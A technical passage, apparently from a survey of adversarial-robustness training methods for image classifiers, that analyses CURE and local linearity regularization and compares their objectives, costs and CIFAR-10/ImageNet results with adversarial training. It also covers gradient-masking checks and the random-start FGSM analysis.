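The finite difference of gradients from before then replaces $Hz$:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \approx \frac{1}{h^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|^2 .$$

The average still requires many random directions, each with its own gradient. If $z$ has length 1 and $u_i$ is the eigenvector for $\lambda_i$, then

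$$\|Hz\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i^2\,(u_i^\top z)^2 .$$

On average, a random direction gives every squared eigenvalue of the Hessian the same small weight, whereas the gradient is partly aligned with the most curved direction even before robust training.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore use a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. They chose the sign because they were defending against attacks with a per-pixel budget, but the gradient itself gave almost identical results. With the factor $1/h^2$ absorbed into the penalty weight $\mu$, the training objective for each image is

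$$\ell(x) + \mu\,\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(x))\|} .$$

The point $x + hz$ is an FGSM example with a step length set by $h$. One-step adversarial training uses the same kind of point, but lowers the loss there instead of the change in the gradient. The two-variable loss $a + 0.2b - c\,ab$ shows the difference, where $c$ is now the strength of the interaction between the pixels. FGSM training keeps raising $c$. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ the gradient changes by $(-c, -c)$, so CURE's penalty is proportional to $2c^2$ and pushes $c$ towards zero. A network cannot lower this penalty by bending the loss downwards at the FGSM point. At $c = 0$, an attacker can still raise the loss by 1.2, all of it through the gradient, and the penalty does not reduce this increase.

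### Settings and cost

CURE is a fine-tuning method. For CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained networks for 20 epochs with the Adam optimizer, lowering the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$. They raised $h$ linearly from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then kept it there. The penalty weight was 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for the much larger WideResNet-28×10. On SVHN, they fixed $h$ at 1.25 and used a penalty weight of 4 for the first ten epochs, 8 for the next five and 12 for the last five.

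The paper gives pixel values from 0 to 255. On that scale, an $h$ of 1.5 would change each value by 0.03 of a level, which is tiny compared with an attack of 8 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would change each value by about 6.9/255, which is most of an 8/255 budget. The experiments probably used the second scale, since the goal was to measure how the gradient varies over the neighbourhood that an attack explores.

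"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" reports that the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong multi-step attack. It also notes that CURE takes only 20 epochs from a pre-trained network, whereas adversarial training normally starts from scratch. However, the paper's adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 also took 20 epochs, so the shorter schedule is not specific to CURE.

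Counting backward passes also leaves out the extra work of double backpropagation. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, timed both methods on the same type of GPU. An epoch took about 500 seconds with CURE, about 500 with three-step adversarial training and about 100 with ordinary training. If training time is proportional to the number of gradients computed, ten-step training takes 11/4 times as long as three-step training. CURE would then be a little under three times as fast per epoch as ten-step training, but no faster than three-step training.

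### Accuracy against adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks with twenty-step PGD at 8/255, and the SVHN network with ten-step PGD at 12/255:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
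| CIFAR-10, WideResNet: ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet: CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet: adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18: ordinary | 96.3% | 0.9% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18: CURE | 91.1% | 28.4% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18: adversarial | 93% | 33% |

The CURE paper's abstract calls the method's robustness "on par" with that of adversarial training. That is too generous, because CURE's robust accuracy is 7.4 points lower on the ResNet-18, 4.4 lower on the WideResNet and 4.6 lower on SVHN, which is between 83% and 90% of what adversarial training reaches. The paper later describes the results as "slightly worse", which fits the WideResNet better than the ResNet-18. CURE's clean accuracy is 1.8 points higher than that of adversarial training on the ResNet-18, but lower on the WideResNet and on SVHN.

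They suggest that the shortfall may arise because adversarial training has effects beyond second order that a curvature penalty misses, or because their choices of $h$ and penalty weight were not the best. The comparison is also inexact, because they took the adversarial training results from other groups' papers. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained from scratch with their own settings.

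Other researchers have had mixed success with CURE. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, report that they could not reproduce its results with either the public code or their own implementation. Srinivas and colleagues did obtain robust networks with it, though against much smaller perturbations. Qin and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, re-evaluating it with softplus, a smooth alternative to the ReLU.

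### Checks for gradient masking

A penalty on input gradients raises the concern of gradient masking, since a network can satisfy it by making the loss flat wherever training measures it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran two checks on the WideResNet. They first increased the number of PGD steps. Robust accuracy was 41.4% with 20 steps and 41.1% with both 40 and 100, so the measured robustness was not simply a result of stopping PGD too early.

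The paper's second check used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients because it estimates slopes by comparing the loss at random pairs of nearby points. Robust accuracy was 44.5%, so SPSA found fewer errors than PGD did. If unreliable gradients had been weakening PGD, one would expect SPSA to find more. The paper also compared how far each attack moved the correct class's logit relative to a wrong class's logit on 1,000 images. The two attacks did about equally well on all but a few images.

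These checks make severe masking unlikely, but they predate AutoAttack, and SOAR (second-order adversarial regularization) shows what they could miss. SOAR is Ma and colleagues' penalty on both the gradient and the Hessian. When they computed it at the unmodified images, the resulting CIFAR-10 network had 89.2% accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, but only 2.9% on adversarial examples made for a separate, undefended network. The network had become almost 100% confident in its predictions, which makes the gradient and the Hessian vanish at the image regardless of how the loss behaves farther away. Because the quadratic approximation uses only these local derivatives, training can reduce the penalty without making the network robust.

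Ma and colleagues then computed the penalty at a point one attack step away from the image, and the network resisted adversarial examples made for other networks. Its accuracy was 56.1% under twenty-step PGD and 54.7% under 1,000 steps. A black-box attack called SimBA left it at 68.6%. The network would therefore have passed both checks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied to CURE. But its accuracy was 18.3% under targeted APGD-DLR, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture fell only from 42.9% under twenty-step PGD to 39.0% under the targeted attack. Even a version of SOAR without the Hessian term did better under that attack, with 27.6%.

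CURE may not share this failure. SOAR estimates curvature with a step of 0.01, so it measures bending very close to one point, while CURE compares gradients at points about 1.5 apart. A network that is flat at the image but steep near the edge of the budget would incur a large penalty under CURE. Srinivas and colleagues also ran targeted APGD on a CURE network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The network's accuracy under this attack was 50.1%, against 55.2% for adversarial training and 22.1% for ordinary training, so most of CURE's robustness was real, at least on that dataset.

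### What one penalized direction can show

CURE penalizes the gradient's change along only one direction per image, but an attacker can use any direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore checked whether the loss surface also became flatter in other directions. During fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the overall size of the Hessian, averaged over 1,000 images, fell along with the curvature in the penalized direction, while robust accuracy rose. By the end, the network's curvature profile closely resembled that of an adversarially fine-tuned network.

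The penalized direction changes as the network trains and differs between images, which may be why flattening spreads to other directions, but the penalty does not guarantee this. An eigenvector of $H$ perpendicular to $z$ contributes nothing to $\|Hz\|^2$, however large its eigenvalue. The penalty also compares gradients at only two points, so it misses a loss that bends one way and then back between them.

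*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) penalizes curvature more directly, using the operator norm of the Hessian (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value). In preliminary experiments on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, the resulting networks were more robust than ones trained with a gradient penalty. These datasets are much easier than CIFAR-10, so the result is weak evidence on whether CURE's use of a single direction limits its robustness.

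CURE and adversarial training produce similar curvature profiles, but CURE's ResNet-18 is 7.4 points behind in robust accuracy. This raises a problem for the causal claim, since if curvature alone determined robustness, networks with nearly the same profile would be about equally robust. The evidence is indirect, because the adversarial-training profile comes from a network fine-tuned on DeepFool examples and the accuracy comes from one that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD. Still, the profile leaves out the gradient, which has a large role in the theorem.

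### Separating curvature from gradient size

The synthesis argument works only if CURE changes curvature without changing other causes of robustness. CURE's penalty does not isolate curvature in this way, because it depends on the absolute change in the gradient. Halving all the gradients cuts the penalty to a quarter, even if the loss is no straighter relative to its slope.

The overlap is probably even larger on training images. A pre-trained network classifies most of them confidently, so $\nabla_x\ell(x)$ is close to zero and the penalty reduces to roughly $\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)\|^2$, the squared norm of the gradient at a perturbed point. Consistent with this, Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images.

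The two quantities are also linked through the structure of the loss. Let $J$ be the matrix of the logits' gradients and $H_k$ the Hessian of logit $k$. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J + \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,H_k ,$$

where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term shrinks with the square of the logits' gradients, so a method that makes those gradients smaller also lowers the curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this happen on ImageNet. They penalized only the size of the gradient, and the average largest eigenvalue at test images fell from about a million to 0.79, nearly the same as the 0.75 that adversarial training produced. By the logic of the synthesis approach, their experiment would support small gradients as the cause just as well as CURE supports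 low curvature.

Srinivas and colleagues came closest to pulling the two apart. They built low-curvature networks (LCNNs), whose design limits how sharply the activations bend and how steep the layers are, without penalizing the input gradient. They compared these with several other methods on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18 and PGD attacks with a limit on Euclidean length. Normalized curvature is again the largest eigenvalue divided by the gradient's length:

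| Training | Gradient length | Largest eigenvalue | Normalized curvature | Robust accuracy, 0.1 | Robust accuracy, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| LCNN and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
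| Adversarial, 3 steps | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The LCNN and the CURE network have similar largest eigenvalues, but the CURE network's gradients are less than half as long, and its robust accuracy at 0.1 is 21.6 points higher. The network trained with a plain gradient penalty has the same gradient length as the CURE network and almost the same robustness, so CURE seems to have worked mostly by shrinking gradients in this experiment.

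Curvature still made some difference. Adding the LCNN design to the gradient penalty cut the largest eigenvalue by four fifths and made the gradients slightly longer, yet robust accuracy rose by 2.3 points at a distance of 0.1 and by 4.6 points at 0.2. The larger gain at 0.2 is expected because the effect of curvature on the loss grows with the square of the distance. Combining CURE with a gradient penalty did better still under targeted APGD, reaching 60.8% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 1.7 points below that of CURE alone, so part of the gain may come from stronger regularization overall.

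The experiment probably understates the role of curvature at the usual budgets. An FGSM step at 8/255 is more than eight times the larger of the two limits here. The eigenvalues also describe the loss at a single point, and the ordinary network used smooth activations so sharp that they were nearly ReLUs. The LCNN design may have removed mainly bends too small to affect an attack, which CURE's large $h$ was meant to ignore.

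Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that reduced curvature is "a driving effect" rather than a mere by-product of adversarial training. There is good evidence that it is more than a by-product. A quadratic loss cannot be robust if it curves strongly upwards, and CURE produced substantial robustness without training a network to classify adversarial examples. But robustness also requires small gradients, and CURE reduces both gradients and curvature, so its results do not isolate the effect of curvature. Lower curvature does not always help either. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) found that adversarially trained networks were most robust when their activation functions had intermediate curvature. A cleaner test of the causal claim would hold the gradient's length fixed and vary the curvature over the full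 distance of an 8/255 attack.

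## Local linearity regularization (LLR)

CURE compares gradients at two points per image, so it can miss curvature elsewhere in the perturbation budget. Local linearity regularization (LLR), which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches the whole budget for the point where the linear approximation of the loss is least accurate, and penalizes the error there, called the local linearity measure, $\gamma$. They wanted to get robustness from fewer attack steps than adversarial training needs, because training with that many steps took an almost prohibitive amount of compute on ImageNet.

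### The bound and the objective

The case for penalizing $\gamma$ starts from a two-line proof. For any perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, add and subtract the linear prediction, then take absolute values:

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x) = \delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x) + \big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\big],$$

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x).$$

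The expression in square brackets is the approximation error at $\delta$, whose absolute value is at most $\gamma$. As a reviewer of Qin and colleagues' NeurIPS paper noted, the result is trivial, but it shows that two quantities together limit how much any attack can raise the loss. If the loss starts low and both quantities are small, no perturbation can push it past $\log 2$, about 0.69. Below that value the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction stays correct.

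The training objective penalizes both quantities:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{LLR}^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)\big| .$$

Here $\delta_{LLR}$ is the perturbation with the largest approximation error, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used $\lambda = 4$, $\mu = 3$ and a weight of 2 on the ordinary loss. For ImageNet at 4/255, they emphasized the gradient term more, with $\lambda = 3$, $\mu = 6$ and a weight of 3 on the ordinary loss.

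LLR's gradient term penalizes the linear change in the loss only along $\delta_{LLR}$, while the bound applies to every perturbation, and the largest linear change any of them can cause is $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. On the two-variable loss from earlier, $a + 0.2b - c\,ab$, the approximation error has size $c$ at all four corners, so the search could end at any of them. At $(1,1)$ the gradient term is 1.2, and training lowers it by shrinking both slopes. At $(1,-1)$ the term is $|1 - 0.2| = 0.8$, and training can also lower it by raising the smaller slope, which makes the gradient larger.

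Another reviewer asked Qin and colleagues why they did not penalize the length of the gradient instead. They had tried this and found that a small weight on the penalty gave no improvement over $\gamma$ alone, while a large weight lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 80%.

### The training loop

Each update has an inner search and an outer step, as in multi-step adversarial training:

1. Compute the loss and the input gradient on the unmodified images.
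2. Draw a starting perturbation $\delta$ at random from the cube.
3. Compute the gradient of the approximation error with respect to $\delta$, move $\delta$ so as to increase the error, and clip it to the budget. Repeat for the chosen number of steps.
4. Add the two penalties at the final $\delta$ to the ordinary loss, and update the weights.

The search uses Adam with a step size of 0.1, as do the measurements of $\gamma$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this step is more than three times the CIFAR-10 budget. Adam's first step moves every entry by about the full step size, however small its gradient, so after clipping the perturbation is at a corner of the cube. A two-step search is therefore much like taking two large FGSM steps to increase the approximation error.

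Each search step takes as much computation as a PGD step, and the outer step takes more than in adversarial training because both penalties require double backpropagation. LLR can therefore save computation only by using fewer steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion judge that, because of its iterative search, LLR takes about as much computation as PGD training.

Qin and colleagues raised the perturbation budget gradually from zero, over 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and over 20 on ImageNet with a final budget of 4/255. Their networks also use batch normalization, which rescales activations by the mean and variance of the current batch. They computed these statistics on the unmodified images and reused them for the perturbed ones, so the approximation error reflects the change in the images and not a change in the scaling.

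### Why flattening the loss also shrinks its slope

Qin and colleagues show that for cross-entropy and squared error, $\gamma$ also limits the gradient term, up to an approximation error. Otherwise, a penalty on $\gamma$ could make one-step attacks accurate without making the network robust, because a linear loss can still be steep.

With $J$ again the matrix of the logits' gradients (the Jacobian), a perturbation changes the logits by roughly $\Delta = J\delta$. Let $H_\nu$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the logits, not the pixels. The proof starts from a quadratic model of the loss:

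$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x) + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_\nu\,\Delta + e(\delta).$$

The model includes the curvature that the loss function adds on top of the logits, but treats the logits themselves as linear in the image. Everything it leaves out goes into the error $e(\delta)$. Both losses are convex in the logits, so the curvature term is never negative. Moving the other terms to one side gives

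$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_\nu\,\Delta \;\le\; \gamma(\epsilon,x) + |e(\delta)| .$$

For cross-entropy, $\Delta^\top H_\nu\Delta$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The linear term $\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)$ is the weighted average of the logit changes minus the change in the correct class's logit. The correct class alone contributes $p_y(\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x))^2$ to the variance, where $p_y$ is its probability, and no other class's contribution is negative. Therefore

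$$|\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x)+|e(\delta)|\big)} .$$

Qin and colleagues reach the same bound by factoring $H_\nu$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For squared error, $\ell = \tfrac12\|y-f(x)\|^2$, the matrix $H_\nu$ is the identity, so $\|\Delta\|^2$ is at most $2(\gamma+|e(\delta)|)$. The linear term is at most $\|\Delta\|$ times the length of the residual $y - f(x)$, which is $\sqrt{2\ell(x)}$. This gives

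$$|\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\ell(x)\,\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x)+|e(\delta)|\big)} .$$

The paper states this bound with a constant larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$, but the argument supports the smaller one.

Both losses curve upwards as the network's outputs change. If a small perturbation changes the outputs a lot, the loss has to depart from its tangent, unless something else cancels the curve. (Cross-entropy does not curve if all the logits rise or fall by the same amount, but that also leaves the loss unchanged.) So the straightforward way to flatten the loss is to shrink the Jacobian, which makes the outputs respond less to the image. A network whose outputs hardly respond to small perturbations is robust, so a linearity penalty can produce robustness as well as an accurate one-step attack.

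Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, about the value that multi-step adversarial training reaches. If $e(\delta)$ were zero, the linear term could be at most 0.47. The loss starts at 0.11, so no perturbation could raise it above $0.11 + 0.47 + 0.10 = 0.68$, just under the threshold of 0.69. With $\gamma$ at 10, the linear term could reach 4.7, and the bound would be useless.

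The bound weakens as $p_y$ falls. When a network is confidently wrong, cross-entropy rises almost in a straight line as the correct class's logit drops, so the loss can be both steep and nearly linear. This matters little for robustness, because the network already misclassifies those images.

The approximation error $e(\delta)$ is a bigger problem. Qin and colleagues argue that the gradient term shrinks along with $\gamma$ if $e(\delta)$ is negligible, but they do not prove that it is. In principle, the logits could bend in a way that exactly cancels the curvature of the loss. The loss would then be linear and steep, $\gamma$ would be zero, and $|e(\delta)|$ would make up the whole bound.

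The error can be substantial even if the logits are linear in the input. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with logistic loss, an attack lowered the margin from 2 to −2 and $\gamma$ was 1.52. The quadratic model accounts for 0.84 of that, and the other 0.68 is approximation error.

One version of the paper describes $\gamma$ in a heading as "a sufficient regularizer by itself". Qin and colleagues used a milder heading in the NeurIPS text, saying that $\gamma$ "bounds the adversarial loss by itself", but this claim also depends on the error being small.

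### Training without the gradient term

If the bound were tight and the error negligible, penalizing $\gamma$ would make the separate gradient term redundant. Qin and colleagues tested this by training with $\mu = 0$.

The LLR experiments used two main attacks, both of which try to raise a wrong class's logit above the correct one's. The Untargeted attack targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. The Multi-Targeted attack, from *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019), tries each wrong class separately and counts an image as robust only if every attempt fails. Each attack ran for 200 steps from each of 20 random starts. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes per image, so the Multi-Targeted attack computes up to 36,000 gradients for each one.

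| Dataset and penalty | Clean accuracy | Untargeted | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\gamma$ only | 84.75% | 50.42% | 49.38% |
| CIFAR-10, both terms | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| ImageNet, $\gamma$ only | 71.4% | 41.3% | not tested |
| ImageNet, both terms | 72.7% | 47.0% | not tested |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, removing the gradient term lowers robust accuracy by only 1.75 points, so most of the robustness comes from penalizing $\gamma$, as the theory predicts. On ImageNet at 4/255, the drop is 5.7 points. The gradient term also raises clean accuracy on both datasets, so it does not trade clean accuracy for robustness.

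The paper does not explain why the gradient term matters more on ImageNet. The approximation error may be larger there. The inner search may also contribute, since it used two steps on ImageNet and ten on CIFAR-10, and a weaker search underestimates $\gamma$.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Qin and colleagues retrained networks with adversarial training, CURE and TRADES to compare these methods with LLR under the same attacks. TRADES, also from 2019, adds a penalty on the difference between a network's predictions for an image and for an attacked copy. The networks below are two sizes of wide residual network with softplus activations, which give the smooth loss that LLR's theory assumes. The budget is 8/255, and the scores, all from 2019, cover the full test set of 10,000 images.

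| Network and training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Untargeted | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-8: adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| WideResNet-28-8: CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| WideResNet-28-8: TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| WideResNet-28-8: LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| WideResNet-40-8: adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
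| WideResNet-40-8: CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| WideResNet-40-8: TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| WideResNet-40-8: LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR has the highest accuracy under the Multi-Targeted attack on both networks, 2.3 and 3.0 points above adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher. Croce and Hein later measured the best LLR model's accuracy at 52.84% with AutoAttack, close to the original 52.81%.

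However, the ranking depends on the attack. Adversarial training beats LLR by 1.5 to 2.5 points under 20-step PGD and also beats it under the Untargeted attack. It falls behind only under the strongest attack.

Qin and colleagues suggest that some gradient masking may remain in the adversarially trained networks, which lose more than 5 points between the Untargeted and Multi-Targeted attacks. LLR loses about 2, and they attribute this smaller drop to its more linear loss surface. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because TRADES loses only about 1 point and does not penalize nonlinearity.

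The comparison also lacks a true one-step attack. The weakest attack in the table is labeled FGSM-20, but it is PGD with 20 sign steps of a tenth of the budget. The scores show that moderately strong and very strong multi-step attacks nearly agree on LLR networks, but they don't show that a single gradient step would be enough. DeepFool, which relies heavily on linear approximations, left an LLR network with 65.87% accuracy, at least 13 points more than the Multi-Targeted attack did. The difference would probably be much smaller on a truly linear surface.

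LLR's lead is small compared with the effect of tuning. The originally published CURE network had a robust accuracy of 37.57% under the Multi-Targeted attack, nearly 8 points below the retrained WideResNet-28-8 version. The published adversarially trained network scored 44.54%, more than 4 points below its retrained version. Qin and colleagues attribute most of these gains to the learning-rate schedule, although softplus alone added about 3 points to adversarial training on the larger network.

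TRADES is the baseline closest to LLR, and one reviewer of Qin and colleagues' paper doubted that the comparison with it was fair. TRADES has a weight that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Well-trained TRADES networks usually had a clean accuracy of 84% to 85%, but the ones retrained for the paper had 87% to 88%, which suggested to the reviewer that the weight favoured clean accuracy too much. Qin and colleagues replied that they had tried many weights and reported the best result.

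The published TRADES network, which has a clean accuracy of 84.91%, scored 52.58% under the Multi-Targeted attack. That is 0.23 points below the best LLR model, or 23 images out of 10,000. This supports calling the two methods about equal, but it does not settle which is better because the published network has a different architecture (WideResNet-34-10).

Andriushchenko and Flammarion state that regularizers of this kind do not achieve higher robustness than standard adversarial training. In the table, LLR is 2 to 3 points more robust than the retrained networks, which contradicts their claim if those networks are a fair baseline. The difference is small enough that the conclusion depends on how well the adversarial training was tuned.

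### ImageNet

Compared with adversarial training, LLR did much better on ImageNet, at least at the smaller budget. Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks and tested them with the Untargeted attack. They also included a network with added layers that remove noise from its internal features (the "denoising model" in the table).

| Budget and training | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
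|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255: adversarial | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255: denoising model | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| 4/255: LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255: adversarial | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255: denoising model | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 16/255: LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, LLR beats adversarial training by 7.3 points in robust accuracy and 3.5 in clean accuracy. LLR took 7 hours to train on 128 Google TPU chips, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training.

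The researchers tested only the first 1,000 images, to save computation. At an accuracy of 47%, a sample of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 7.3-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. They did not run the Multi-Targeted attack, which on ImageNet must go through 1,000 classes and could take several days even on 50 GPUs, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower than reported. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models more than that of LLR models. If ImageNet follows the same pattern, LLR would keep its lead.

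It is less clear how much of the lead comes from linearity. With $\gamma$ as the only penalty, LLR's robust accuracy was 41.3%, which is 1.6 points above adversarial training, a difference within the sampling error. The other 5.7 points came from adding the gradient term. The result is good evidence that LLR trains robust ImageNet networks efficiently, but weaker evidence that a near-linear loss makes them more robust.

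At 16/255, LLR is no more robust than adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is 12.9 points lower. An attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class succeeded on 43.8% of images against LLR and 40.0% against adversarial training. Qin and colleagues suspect that this perturbation budget is too large, since none of the methods reaches 8% robust accuracy. In one of their examples, the attack visibly changed the image, erasing the kerb beside a bobsled run and drawing faint shapes on the white background.

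The training schedule may also have hurt LLR. According to the paper's appendix, the budget was to rise from 0 to 16/255 over 90 epochs, but training ended after 55. If both figures are correct and the increase was steady, the network never trained on a budget above about 10/255. The two competing networks at 16/255 came from another group's published work, so their training conditions also differed.

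### Inner steps and training time

LLR's highest CIFAR-10 scores and its fivefold speed-up come from different settings. The CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison used 10 inner steps for the smaller architecture and 15 for the larger, so training them took considerable compute. The speed-up was measured on ImageNet, where LLR used 2 steps and adversarial training used 30.

Qin and colleagues did test LLR with very few steps on CIFAR-10, using WideResNet-28-8 and no gradient term:

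| Training | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.0% |
| LLR | 1 | 93.03% | 1.6% |
| LLR | 2 | 90.46% | 44.5% |

A reviewer of Qin and colleagues' paper asked why minimizing an upper bound on the loss should be better than minimizing the worst loss, as PGD training does. The two-step results show why. If the search always found the worst perturbation, adversarial training would be enough on its own. With a weak search, adversarial training favors a curved surface, whereas LLR penalizes curvature because it counts a loss far below the tangent as an error just as much as one far above it. The straighter surface then makes the next weak search more reliable.

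On test images, the network trained with two-step LLR had $\gamma$ values similar to those of a network adversarially trained with 20 steps. Perturbations computed against the network adversarially trained with two steps, however, looked like random noise, which Qin and colleagues regard as a common sign of gradient masking.

LLR also fails when its search uses only one step. Its clean accuracy of 93.03% is close to that of ordinary training, which suggests that the penalty barely constrained the network. This is probably because a single step rarely found the points where the linear approximation was worst, so training could keep the error small at the points the search reached and leave it large elsewhere. A linearity penalty depends on a search that finds points with large error, though LLR seems to need a less thorough search than adversarial training does.

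Using more than two steps still improves robustness. With ten steps and no gradient term, the same architecture reached 49.38% robust accuracy, almost 5 points more than with two steps, but its clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower.

On ImageNet, 30-step adversarial training took 36 hours and two-step LLR took 7. Thirty-step adversarial training computes about 31 gradients per image at each update. If training time is proportional to the number of gradients, LLR's time corresponds to roughly six gradients per image, the same number that five-step adversarial training computes. LLR would then be faster than ten-step adversarial training, but by less than a factor of two.

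Few-step adversarial training is therefore the most important comparison for judging computational efficiency, but the ImageNet experiments do not include it. On CIFAR-10, the four-step adversarial training described earlier reached 45.9% robust accuracy on a slightly wider network, while two-step LLR reached 44.5% with roughly the same amount of computation. LLR's clean accuracy was 2.8 points higher. On that dataset, a few extra attack steps improve robustness about as much as the linearity penalty does, without requiring double backpropagation.

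## Keeping one-step adversarial training close to linear

CURE and LLR penalize nonlinearity instead of training on adversarial examples. Other methods still train on FGSM examples but keep FGSM accurate by shortening or adjusting the attack's step, or by penalizing nonlinearity. FGSM training already makes a network robust until catastrophic overfitting sets in, so these additions only have to prevent that overfitting.

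### Shorter perturbations

The cheapest change is a random start, which Wong and colleagues added to FGSM in 2020. Their method draws noise $\eta$ uniformly from the cube, computes the gradient at the noisy image, takes a sign step of $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$ and clips the result to the budget:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta))\big).$$

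This needs no more gradient computations than FGSM, and it prevents the collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wong and colleagues suggested that the noise helps by making the training perturbations more diverse, since plain FGSM only produces perturbations at the corners of the cube.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected this explanation because PGD training works just as well when every perturbation is at a corner. They argue that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation. At the recommended step size, 62.5% of pixel values end up at the edge of the budget, and the rest move by between $0.25\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. In general, the root mean square change per pixel value is

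$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\epsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}} .$$

For $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$ this is $0.89\epsilon$, or about 7/255 at a budget of 8/255. The linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance.

If length explains the benefit of the random start, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using early stopping to select a checkpoint from before any collapse. At a test budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 36.35% for ordinary FGSM training, 45.35% for FGSM with the shorter step and 45.60% with the random start. The difference between the last two is within the variation between training runs. The formula also fits Wong and colleagues' finding that the random start stops helping if the step is too large, since at $\alpha = 2\epsilon$ the root mean square is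 $\epsilon$, the same as for plain FGSM.

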